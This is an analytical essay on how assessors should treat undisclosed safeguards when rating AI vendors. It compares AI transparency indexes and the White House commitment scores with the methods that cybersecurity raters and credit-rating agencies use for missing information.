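*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied both sides of the disclosure problem with a simple laboratory game. A sender privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers made higher guesses. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom suppose, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1.

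Senders did reveal favorable numbers and withhold unfavorable ones, but many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. This means senders were taking advantage of receivers who gave them too much credit, rather than staying silent by mistake.

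Buyers of AI products are like receivers who get no feedback. A company might choose a transcription tool once every few years and never learn how long a silent vendor kept its recordings. The experiment therefore suggests that buyers will be too generous to silent vendors, and that an assessor who scores silence as zero could correct for this. But the senders in the game always knew their number and could reveal it for free. A sceptical receiver would therefore be right to guess 1 when a sender stayed silent, but the same scepticism would often be wrong about a vendor whose website doesn't mention a safeguard.

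Shoppers seem to make the same mistake as the receivers. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), the economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. While labels were voluntary, all of the low-fat dressings had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not, so shoppers could have known that a dressing without a label was not low-fat. Yet sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly after labels became compulsory, so some shoppers evidently had not realized this.

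Film distributors profit from a similar mistake by not showing a film to critics before it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, compared 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10 to 30 percent more in the United States than similar films. Some filmgoers apparently didn't suspect that the distributor expected bad reviews.

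Professional buyers may be more alert. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The four companies in the index that do so averaged 68 points, more than double the average for those selling to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants to know about its training data, evaluations and safeguards. But Amazon, the fourth company, scored only 39, so selling mainly to businesses doesn't guarantee openness.

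### When secrecy is reasonable

Publishing information about an AI safeguard carries three common risks for the vendor: attackers may learn something useful, a court may hold the vendor to what it wrote, and competitors may copy the safeguard.

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends mostly on how detailed it is. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that only employees who need a model's weights can access them, but would gain considerably from learning those employees' names and the systems they use. Likewise, a vendor can say which kinds of request a misuse filter blocks without revealing what triggers it. Security is therefore often a good reason to say little about how a safeguard works, but seldom a good reason not to mention that it exists.

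There are exceptions. A bank that watches for insider theft may not want its staff to know it is watching, and an AI company could have the same reason not to disclose that it monitors employees with access to its model weights. Some companies also share security information with governments or each other under terms that forbid publishing it.

An assessor can test a vendor's claim that it must keep a safeguard secret by checking what competitors have disclosed. Wan and colleagues think a company can disclose enough to meet their indicator on preventing the theft of model weights with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both met it, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

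Google's reasons for withholding information vary with the subject. It says that details about training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that computing figures could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also says the industry has no standard way of reporting environmental effects. An assessor can examine each argument separately. Anthropic's statement that the information is proprietary is much less useful because it is the same for 27 of the 100 indicators.

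Even a blanket refusal to disclose is more useful to an assessor than silence, because the assessor can be fairly sure that the search didn't miss a page. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. A refusal is still no evidence that a safeguard is absent, and an assessor should record it separately from an ordinary blank.

Legal risk seems to affect what companies publish about their models. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published results of capability tests, but only four published results of pre-release risk evaluations when the model came out. Wan and colleagues note that good capability results help sell a model, while reporting a risk could make lawsuits more likely if the model later harms someone. They also think copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, deter companies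 from describing their training data. By contrast, all 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

The same reasoning applies to a data-retention limit. A vendor that deletes recordings after 30 days but occasionally fails to delete a backup is safer from a lawsuit if it never promised 30 days, so its lawyers might well prefer a policy that says "as long as necessary". This makes silence and vagueness weaker evidence that a safeguard is absent, but it also means the vendor isn't willing to be held to the practice, which a buyer may care about even if the practice exists.

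Fear of competitors explains secrecy about computing power better than secrecy about safeguards. Google argues that the amount of computing used, combined with other facts about a model, could reveal its approach. IBM and Writer both published this figure, and IBM also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total. But neither company trains the largest models. The developers whose models outsiders think used the most computing power disclose the least about it, which may be justified if they have more to lose.

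A rival would gain much less from copying a vendor's 30-day deletion schedule than from copying its training method. The vendor would lose a selling point, but the rival's customers would be safer. Regulators therefore have less reason to accept competition as an excuse for silence about ordinary safeguards, though the excuse is stronger for an expensive new method of detecting misuse.

### Eleven zeros for protecting model weights

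In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024.

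The average overall score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Protection of model weights did worst, with an average of 17 percent. It had three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Eleven companies scored zero on all three. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, because one of its charts gives Palantir full marks although the text lists Palantir among the eleven. The 17 percent fits the text.)

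A zero in this study means that the researchers' search did not find enough public documentation. There may have been none, or the researchers may have considered what they found too thin. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, since only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its promise without publishing evidence. They defend scoring public disclosures on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that companies have spoken in favor of transparency.

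Some of the zeros are closer to "not applicable". Wang and colleagues say that several signatories develop few models or none, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. IBM and Meta both publish the weights of their flagship models for anyone to download. The commitment would still cover those models before release, but the danger of theft is smaller and shorter-lived.

The study dealt with this problem differently when it scored another commitment, which was to mark AI-generated audio and images so people can recognize them. Companies that don't make audio or image models received full credit because they had nothing to mark. Fourteen companies scored 100 percent, and the average was 92 percent. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84 percent. A company without a relevant product could therefore score 100 percent on marking images and zero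 on guarding weights.

The later transparency index is the best available check on the eleven zeros, but it covers only two of those companies, IBM and Meta. IBM earned the index's point for describing how it prevents theft, while Meta did not. Most of the improvement in the index since 2024 came from AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer, which were not in the White House study. IBM's point is direct evidence that one of the eleven had more to say than it had published, though IBM may have added protections after the study. Several of the others probably had protections too, but that inference rests on background knowledge, not on anything they have disclosed about their weights.

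Some zeros in the same study are easier to interpret. Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which they could do by offering rewards or by including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Such a program has to be public to work, so most of the eight probably had none for AI flaws.

The eleven zeros for protecting weights mainly show that the public could not tell whether companies had kept a public promise. That is a fair criticism of the companies and of the White House, which created no way to check.

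### Publishing what earns points

Scoring can lead vendors to publish more without being more informative. They can choose subjects on which they do well, use wording that is hard to disprove, or write to suit the scoring rubric.

Both studies show the first of these. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. In the transparency index, eight of 13 companies listed the safeguards they added during the later stages of training, but only three published evidence of how well they work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know before trusting the results.

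Grossman's and Milgrom's argument implies that readers should assume missing results are poor. This is sometimes unfair, because a company may not have run the test. But an untested safeguard is worth less to a buyer than one that has passed, so the buyer should discount it either way.

Vague wording lets a vendor say something without committing to it. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as a way it encourages outsiders to find flaws but did not say that the bounty covers its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. Meta said that publishing facts about its models met its promise to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but required more than public disclosure for information sharing.

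Giving partial credit for vague statements can lead vendors to prefer them to specific ones. Suppose a specific promise earns 1 point but exposes the vendor to legal risk it values at 0.6 points, while a vague promise earns half a point and carries no risk. The vendor nets 0.4 points from the specific promise and 0.5 from the vague one, so it will choose the vague one. If vague promises earned nothing, it would choose the specific one. Ranking Digital Rights' half marks for partial disclosure could encourage vagueness in this way, while LSEG's rule of giving nothing for partial information would avoid it. Like the zero rule, however, LSEG's rule would lead a vendor that values its legal risk at more than 1 point to say nothing, and readers would lose even the vague statement.

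The transparency index shows the benefits and dangers of writing for a rubric. In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format. Part of IBM's score of 95 must reflect its skill at answering the questions, and a company with similar practices that put less effort into the form would have scored lower.

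Many of IBM's answers nevertheless contain claims that could be proved false. On risk evaluation, for instance, it gave separate test scores for seven kinds of harm, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information, which anyone can check by rerunning the tests. Text written to satisfy a rubric is useful if companies need this sort of detail to score points, rather than a nearly worthless assurance that they "take safety seriously".

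In earlier editions of the index, a company could earn a point just for saying that its language model could do "text generation", though readers learned nothing from that. For 2025, the researchers instead asked which capabilities the company had specifically trained the model to improve.

### Fewer participants and lower scores

For the 2024 transparency index, the researchers contacted 19 companies, and 14 submitted reports on their own practices. For 2025, they contacted 23, and only seven agreed to do so. The average score fell from 58 to 40.69, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

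The index's criteria and the set of companies it scored both changed in 2025, so comparing its scores with the previous year's could exaggerate how much more secretive companies became. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, warns readers that the criteria had changed, though its title suggests a simple decline. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 36 were revised versions of older ones. The researchers also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22 points.

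The decline is smaller among the nine companies that appear in both editions, though seven of them scored lower in 2025. AI21 Labs fell slightly. The average for the other eight fell roughly 6 points, from about 53 to about 47, while the index as a whole fell 17. Among those eight, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Some companies withdrew information they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and no longer gave the list of prohibited behaviors it had provided for Llama 2.

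One of these changes concerns a safeguard. In 2024 OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The corresponding 2025 material for its o3 model mentioned little more than the model's ability to refuse certain image requests. An assessor who looked only at the 2025 material and applied the zero rule could report that OpenAI had no process for suspending abusive users. More likely by far, the process continued and the new document left it out. A recent statement that a vendor no longer repeats should raise the assessor's estimate that the safeguard exists, though it deserves a lower confidence grade than a current statement.

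### Whether low marks encourage disclosure or withdrawal

The best evidence that low marks encourage disclosure comes from the first two editions of the index. The researchers published scores for ten companies in October 2023, and all six that have appeared in every edition scored higher in May 2024. Amazon and AI21 Labs, which started with only 12 and 25 points, improved the most. Companies also began preparing standardized reports and set up internal processes for the index.

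Still, the rise may not have been a response to low marks, because the switch to company-written reports in 2024 would have raised scores by itself. In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to facts that outsiders could not have found. They also compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company publishes a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in openness.

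Among the nine companies in both editions, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had the lowest scores in 2024, between 41 and 49, and all three submitted reports again. Anthropic and Mistral scored higher, at 51 and 55, but did not submit again. This suggests that low marks don't drive companies away, though nine companies are too few to settle the matter. Anthropic also hadn't withdrawn entirely, since it later discussed its draft results with the researchers at length.

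The companies that declined gave other reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Companies may not give their real reasons, and "too busy" could easily mean that a low score last time had not lost the company any customers.

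How assessors treat companies that decline to report may matter more than how harshly they score. The researchers considered six of the companies that sent no report too important to leave out, so they scored them anyway. The other ten, including Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. The ranking therefore shows xAI near the bottom with 14 points and omits Apple. A company expecting a poor result is better off being left out, which few readers notice, than being ranked low. Scoring every important company, or at least listing those that declined next to the scores, would remove most of that advantage.

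Low marks also seem to motivate companies at the bottom of a ranking more than those in the middle. The index ranked five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. An assessor who wants them to publish more could set a fixed standard that customers or regulators require. Otherwise, a company in the middle can feel safe as long as its rivals publish no more than it does.

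The timing of a low mark probably matters too. The companies that saw draft scores in 2025 could still raise them by publishing something. A vendor that first learns of its zeros from a published ranking has to wait for the next edition, and may find it easier to dispute the method. The zero rule is therefore more likely to produce disclosures if the assessor sends each vendor a list of its blanks before publication and says exactly what evidence would fill them. Even then, a small vendor with no lawyer or security staff may not find the points worth the work of answering, and its zeros will show little about its safeguards.

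## What security ratings do about controls they cannot see

Firms that rate cybersecurity from outside depend much less on what a company publishes, because they look at its computers. Bitsight (2026), one of the oldest of these firms, rates hundreds of thousands of organizations but has only about 3,400 customers, so most of its ratings are unsolicited. Its competitor SecurityScorecard rates more than 12 million. Insurers use the scores to price policies, and purchasing departments use them to check suppliers.

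Security raters can't see much of a company's security either, but they treat the missing information differently than most AI assessors do. They have had about a decade to compare their scores with breaches.

### From a scan to a score

The rater first identifies which internet addresses and domain names belong to a company, using public registries and its own techniques. It then probes those addresses to see which ports (numbered entry points for network services) are open, which software responds and how old that software is. It also uses sensors around the internet to detect traffic from infected machines. Bitsight doesn't try to break in. SecurityScorecard scans about 3.9 billion addresses every ten days, on more than 1,400 ports.

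Sohval (2025), in *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, SecurityScorecard's account of its own method, gives the example of a company with three "open resolvers". These are directory servers that answer queries from anyone, which lets attackers use them to flood a victim with traffic. The three findings affect the company's score as follows:

1. The scanner detects the three servers, and SecurityScorecard matches their addresses to the company.
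2. It compares the company with others of similar size. Only 12 percent of them have this flaw, and those that do have two such servers on average.
3. It turns the count into a modified z-score, which is 0 for no findings and 1 for the average number at that size. Three is worse than average, so the company gets more than 1.
4. It multiplies this by a weight that reflects how closely the flaw correlates with breaches, and adds the weighted results for every other flaw.
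5. It adjusts the total for size and converts it to a score out of 100 and a letter, from A (90 or more) to F (below 60).

If the company fixes all three servers, its z-score for this flaw drops to 0 and the flaw stops lowering its score.

Bitsight grades each company on 26 subjects, such as open ports, by comparing it with all the others. The top 10 percent get an A and the bottom 20 percent an F. Upkeep, such as patching and correct settings, makes up 70.5 percent of the rating, signs of infection 27 percent and risky file sharing 2.5 percent. Ratings currently run from 300 to 820. If a company closes a port and Bitsight can confirm it, the rating changes immediately. If Bitsight can't confirm it, the old finding counts for 60 days.

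### Counting faults instead of safeguards

Scanning can expose a false promise, which reading documents usually can't. For example, a company may promise to install security updates within a week, but a scanner can detect that its web server is running a version from three years ago.

The method works only for things that leave a trace on the internet. Bitsight says it generally can't see how a company has set up its internal network, or whether the company has *compensating controls*, which are measures that make a visible flaw less dangerous. For example, an outdated server might hold no data and have no connection to the rest of the network, but from outside it looks like any other outdated server.

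Some controls that scanners cannot detect, such as rehearsing the response to a breach, seem to matter. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organizations that regularly hold such rehearsals are 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. The rehearsals may not cause the whole difference, since organizations that hold them are probably careful in other ways too.

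Under Cloudflare's zero rule, a company would lose points for never mentioning its rehearsals. SecurityScorecard wouldn't deduct points for that omission, because it counts only faults. A company with no findings in a category gets 100 for it. Signs of good practice earn no points, so a company with excellent backups and one with no backups can get the same score. Bitsight gives credit for some good practices, but only ones it can observe.

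A rating based on visible faults can be too low or too high. Sohval says that SecurityScorecard's score will probably be too low when it misses a compensating control, because the rated company loses points for a flaw that is less dangerous than it looks. A score can be too high when the worst flaws are inside the network, where the rater cannot see them. SecurityScorecard acknowledges that small businesses may look better than they are, since so little of their equipment is visible. These businesses tend to do badly when assessors count documents instead.

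### Default grades for missing data

Bitsight's *Risk Vector Grading with Insufficient Data* sets a separate default for each subject. The table gives some of them.

| What Bitsight looks for | Result if it finds nothing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures that help prove an email came from the company (DKIM) | C, the middle of the scale | Bitsight can't verify that the company prevents forged email |
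| Encryption certificates | The middle of the scale | A firewall or another company's system may be hiding them |
| Open ports | The rating goes up | A company doesn't have to run any open services |
| Outdated desktop software | The equivalent of a perfect grade | None given; the rule also applies if Bitsight sees too few devices |
| Past security incidents | No effect | Known incidents lower the rating, but having none doesn't raise it |

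Most of these defaults make sense. An email signature is a safeguard, and if Bitsight can't find one, the company may not use one. An open port is a possible fault that a scanner would probably detect, so if it finds none, there are probably none. The default for desktop software is harder to defend, because a company whose laptops Bitsight has barely seen gets the equivalent of a perfect grade.

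When Bitsight can no longer see a company's email signatures or certificates, it keeps the company's last grade for up to 340 days if that grade was better than the default (although an example on the same page uses 400 days). If the last grade was worse, it rises to the default when the old findings expire. For email signatures, a B can therefore last most of a year, while a D becomes a C after 60 days.

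This rule could reward companies for hiding weak security. A company with bad certificates might improve its grade by blocking Bitsight's scanner, and Bitsight acknowledges that some firewalls may already block such tools. An AI assessor who gave undocumented safeguards a middling score would create a similar incentive to leave weak safeguards undocumented.

Bitsight also labels a rating "Low Confidence" when it can't find and verify enough of a company's equipment (*Low Confidence Ratings*, 2024). The label is useful, but a company can avoid it with a single active internet address, so a buyer shouldn't take its absence to mean that Bitsight has seen most of the company.

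Many small companies have no internet addresses of their own because they rent computing from providers such as Amazon or Microsoft. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) argues that, for this reason, scans can't meaningfully assess a substantial share of the more than 30 million small and medium-sized businesses in the United States. Many AI startups are probably in the same position. The researchers instead trained a model to estimate a company's risk of a breach from the software on its website, and could collect this information for more than 95 percent of sites. Like a peer average, such an estimate may overstate the risk for an unusually careful company.

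### How well the scores predict breaches

The raters' own figures show a strong link between low ratings and breaches. Bitsight has compiled more than 16,000 security incidents and says that companies with low ratings are over five times as likely to be breached as those with high ratings. SecurityScorecard says that a company with an F is 13.8 times as likely to be breached as one with an A; its earlier figure was 7.7.

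SecurityScorecard weights each flaw by how strongly it correlates with breaches. If it then tested the score on the same breaches, the test would overstate how well the score predicts them. Both firms also have to rely on known breaches, and Sohval says that as many as 60 to 89 percent go unreported.

Even a large ratio can leave a buyer unsure whether a particular company will be breached. If 0.5 percent of companies with an A suffered a breach in a given year, a ratio of 13.8 would mean that 6.9 percent of those with an F did and about 93 percent did not.

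The most independent study, *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021), compared Bitsight's ratings of 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach with those of 331 similar hospitals that hadn't. Bitsight supplied the ratings but no funding, though Johnson had advised the company in its early days and held options in it.

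Each extra rating point was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of a breach, or about 45 percent lower odds for 100 points. The analysis allowed for fixed differences between hospitals, so size alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the estimates for particular ratings were very imprecise. At a rating of 400, the predicted chance of a breach was 38 percent, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 74 percent. The abstract gives lower probabilities for poorly rated hospitals than the body of the paper does. The predicted probabilities are also far too high for an ordinary hospital, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample in which nearly half the hospitals had been breached.

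Many hospital breaches involved lost or stolen records or staff who looked at files without permission. A scanner can't detect these directly, but the rating may still predict them to some extent if hospitals that neglect their servers also neglect staff training.

Insurers can partly get around the problem of unreported breaches because they have their clients' private claims. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight's data with the claims and incident notices of 12,000 organizations from 2018 to 2021. Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its components had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data with Bitsight, which makes the result more credible than Bitsight's own tests. The 365,000 organizations mentioned in Bitsight's press release (2022) are those in the security data, not those matched to insurance records.

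In a 2024 study of Bitsight's data on 62,000 organizations, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that those with poor results in certain areas tended to have more incidents and claims, according to Bitsight (2024). Gallagher Re calls its analysis independent, but it is a business partner of Bitsight, as Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights* reports.

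An earlier study by the same group, Gallagher (2022), was less favorable to scans. It found that a company's revenue predicted claims better than anything a scanner detected, and that only a small share of the scan data improved the predictions. The most useful technical measure was how quickly a company installed security updates. Captive International's *Gallagher Re unveils new cyber white paper* adds that scans were particularly good at identifying the worst 20 percent of risks. It is therefore reasonable to ask a supplier with a very low score more questions, but the difference between two good scores may mean little.

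### Computers assigned to the wrong company

A rater can detect a flaw correctly and blame the wrong company for it. Outside security testers checked a random sample of SecurityScorecard's records and found that 94 percent of the matches between internet addresses and companies were correct (Sohval). At that rate, a company with 50 listed addresses would have about three that belong to someone else. The figure doesn't measure how many of the company's own addresses are missing from the list.

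Cloud and telecommunications companies are especially hard to rate, because their customers control many of the machines at their IP addresses. Bitsight says that correcting its list of a company's equipment usually doesn't change the rating, and that when it does, the rating is as likely to rise as to fall. This is reassuring about the average company, but if a company has only three addresses, a single infected machine that belongs to someone else could affect its rating a lot.

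The rater can also misunderstand what a machine is for. Bitsight acknowledges in *Testing related Networks* that it can't always tell why a company's network is sending suspicious traffic. In those cases it leaves the addresses in the rating and lets the company add an explanation.

Different raters can also disagree about the same company. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Caramancion, Keskin and colleagues, 2021) compared several firms' scores for one organization and found that they were similar but did not fully agree. One organization is too few to show how common large disagreements are.

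### The 2017 principles and the right to dispute a score

By 2017, large companies were complaining that they couldn't tell how raters had reached their scores. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017) quotes JPMorgan's head of information security, Rohan Amin, who objected that the methods were proprietary. That June, the US Chamber of Commerce published its Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings, with support from raters and the companies they rated. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) gives the full text and lists 44 supporters, including Bitsight, SecurityScorecard, JPMorgan and Microsoft.

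There are six principles:

- **Transparency:** Raters explain their methods and data, and let any rated organization see its own rating.
- **Dispute, correction and appeal:** A rated organization can challenge its rating and supply corrected data. The rater marks the rating as disputed until it settles the matter.
- **Accuracy and validation:** Raters use data or label a judgment as expert opinion, test their methods, and promptly update ratings once they have verified a correction.
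- **Model governance:** Raters warn customers before changing their methods and explain the likely effect on ratings.
- **Independence:** Buying or not buying a rater's services has no direct effect on a rating, and organizations that aren't customers can also challenge theirs.
- **Confidentiality:** Raters protect what an organization reveals during a dispute and don't publicize individual ratings.

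The principles are voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them, but both leading raters have a dispute process. At Bitsight, an internal committee decides appeals. SecurityScorecard accepts or rejects a challenge within 48 hours on average and updates the score within another few days. It charges nothing for challenges and accepts evidence of internal controls, so a company can get credit for a safeguard that no scanner could detect. SecurityScorecard's *Cybersecurity trust and transparency* says the company also publishes live figures on challenges and wrongly assigned addresses.

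However, companies have little reason to challenge a score that is too high, so disputes will mostly correct errors that hurt the rated company. Disputes also favor companies with staff who check their ratings and can assemble evidence.

Progress on transparency has been slower. Forrester (2024), a research firm that evaluates these products, wrote that trust was the most important thing they had traditionally lacked, partly because their scoring was poorly explained. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) still treats commercial ratings as black boxes, and proposes a model that a company could use to estimate how much a repair would improve its score without seeing the rater's formula.

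Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) predicts that security ratings will lose influence as customers look for help deciding which problems to fix. It warns that scanning a company's external systems "can only tell you so much".

### Which parts would work for AI products

With an ordinary account, an assessor could check four of the hypothetical meeting assistant's ten safeguards: the second login step, the access log, the misuse filter and the protection against prompt injection. The other six concern stored files, employees, training data, testing before release and what the vendor does after a breach. Of the four undocumented safeguards, the assessor could check only the protection against prompt injection. Checking it would narrow the score range from 50–90 to either 50–80 or 60–90, depending on the result.

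A clean result deserves credit only if the assessor would probably have detected the fault. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors leave a database open to the internet, and a scanner detects 18 of them. Of the 82 vendors that pass, 80 (98 percent) have no open database. Now suppose 20 of the 100 keep recordings past their own deletion deadline. No scanner can detect this, so all 100 pass, and the share of passing vendors without the fault is still only 80 percent. Giving full marks for "no findings" would therefore be sensible for open databases but meaningless for deletion.

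AI assessors could therefore copy Bitsight's practice of setting a default for each topic and publishing the reason. For example, an undocumented bug bounty could score zero, while an undocumented retention limit could count as unknown and get a low confidence grade.

The dispute process would also work well for AI products, particularly the rule that a rater marks a score as disputed while checking the evidence. The confidentiality principle fits less well, because an index meant to shame companies into publishing more has to name them, and readers can't check a score that depends on private documents. An assessor could accept such documents and still show readers which points depend on them.

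The security raters' record of predicting breaches doesn't apply to AI assessments. None of the five compared earlier has been similarly tested against later incidents. A good security rating for an AI vendor is also mainly evidence about its network, and a company with well-maintained servers may still train its models on customers' private conversations.

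## What credit-rating agencies do when they have only public information

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. It is given as a grade on a fixed scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to lower grades. Borrowers with lower grades pay more interest, and many funds refuse to buy junk bonds, which are those graded below BBB.

Credit-rating agencies have long graded companies that don't cooperate with them. Like security raters, they can compare their grades with what happened later. Researchers have used records of both to study whether agencies treat missing information too harshly.

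### Ratings with and without the company's help

A solicited rating is one that a borrower requests from an agency and usually pays for. Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, described its process in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets* (2006). An analyst gathers information, a committee votes on the rating, and the company can check the draft announcement for errors and confidential facts. The company may share private information but doesn't have to. Hannover Re (2003), a large German company that insures other insurers, said it usually gave two agencies its business plans, its strategic goals and its private view of the money it had set aside for claims.

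The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) defines unsolicited credit ratings as those an agency assigns "other than upon request". Agencies normally base these ratings on public information, but Moody's (2005) pointed out in a letter to European regulators that companies sometimes participate fully in ratings they did not request. The fact that a rating is unsolicited therefore does not show how much information the agency had.

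A rating based only on public information can still draw on a lot of evidence, because large borrowers publish audited accounts. AI vendors publish nothing comparable about their safeguards.

Private access doesn't guarantee a better rating, because a company can mislead an assessor in private too. The three big agencies rated the energy company Enron above junk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001. S&P's president told a Senate committee that Enron staff had admitted deliberately misleading the agencies. Egan-Jones, a small rival that refuses inside information, told the same hearing that it had downgraded Enron earlier. Egan-Jones chose its own examples, so the Enron case doesn't show that public information is generally enough.

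### S&P's "pi" ratings

S&P used to mark some ratings with the letters "pi", for "public information". Because the mark was part of the grade, anyone who copied the grade into a report or spreadsheet would normally copy the warning too.

In 2003 S&P withdrew its "pi" ratings from many insurers. Insurance Journal (2003) reports that S&P wanted to use its analysts elsewhere, and that it dropped many or all of these ratings in sectors where it already rated plenty of companies with their cooperation. It lowered ratings before withdrawing them, based on the latest public information. An insurer's final "pi" rating could therefore be a downgrade that S&P would not update.

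S&P withdrew more of its "pi" ratings in 2014. In an analysis quoted by Insurance Journal (2014), Litmus, a firm that follows insurance ratings, said that S&P had typically explained such withdrawals by a lack of public information but this time cited a lack of market interest. Nobody paid S&P directly for a "pi" rating, so S&P benefited only if the rating made its other products more valuable. Litmus was surprised that none of the withdrawn ratings interested anyone, and suspected that S&P had made a general decision to stop rating companies that hadn't asked to be rated. The other three main insurance raters had also cut back or ended their unsolicited ratings.

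The "pi" mark seems to have disappeared for commercial reasons, not because it confused readers. AI assessors who rate vendors without charging them may face the same commercial pressure, and they would probably drop small vendors first.

### Three explanations for the lower grades

Unsolicited ratings tend to be lower than solicited ones. *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?* (Poon, 2003) found this in S&P's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?* (Poon and Firth, 2005) found the same in 1,060 bank ratings.

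One explanation for the low grades is that weaker companies are less likely to ask for a rating. Poon found that companies that hadn't asked S&P for a rating were in worse financial shape. *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Poon and Chan, 2010) examined S&P's ratings of nonfinancial firms from 1998 to 2003 and found that larger and more profitable firms were more likely to seek a rating, while firms with more debt were less likely to. If this fully explained the low grades, they would be accurate.

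Weaker issuers probably don't fully explain why unsolicited ratings are lower, at least for banks. Van Roy (2013) examined one sample of banks rated by Fitch and another rated by S&P, and found that unsolicited ratings were still lower after controlling for observable differences between banks. The gap also didn't seem to arise because better banks were more willing to ask for ratings. Van Roy concluded that unsolicited ratings were lower because they relied on public information.

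This second explanation, caution about missing information, can be fair or unfair. Suppose a bank's public accounts suggest that its chance of default is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. An agency that grades many such banks as 3 percent risks will be right on average, while one that grades them as 5 percent risks "to be safe" will be too harsh. An AI assessor faces much the same choice between estimating the probability that an undocumented safeguard exists and treating it as absent.

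The third explanation is that agencies give unfavorable ratings to press companies into paying. In a mathematical model by Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2014), an agency can publish an unfavorable rating of a company that refuses to buy one. This threat lets the agency charge higher fees, and publishing unfavorable ratings also improves its reputation by showing investors that it doesn't inflate ratings. Every company that qualifies for a favorable rating buys one, so all unsolicited ratings are unfavorable.

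Those low ratings are accurate in the model. The agency can profit from the threat of rating weak companies without lying about them. The accuracy of unsolicited ratings therefore doesn't show whether an agency is pressuring companies. Ratings can be fair even when it is, and excessive caution could also make them too low.

### What later defaults show

Companies have been graded too low if they default less often than others with the same grade. *Rating opaque borrowers* (Bannier, Behr and Güttler, 2010) applied this test to defaults by borrowers outside the United States between 1996 and 2006, and the results differed for each kind of company.

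| Kind of company | Were the low unsolicited grades deserved? |
|---|---|
| Industrial firms | Unclear. Excessive caution may have played a part, but weaker firms' reluctance to ask for ratings may also explain the gap |
| Insurers | Unclear, because the data were too limited |
| Banks | Apparently not, since there was strong evidence that excessive caution was an important cause |

*Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* (Gibert, 2020) reports that banks outside the United States with unsolicited S&P ratings later had lower default rates. Bannier and colleagues also found that the more opaque a bank was, the further its grade seemed to fall below what it deserved. This pattern is consistent with caution about missing information, but an agency that wanted to pressure a bank would also find it easiest to do so where outsiders could check the least.

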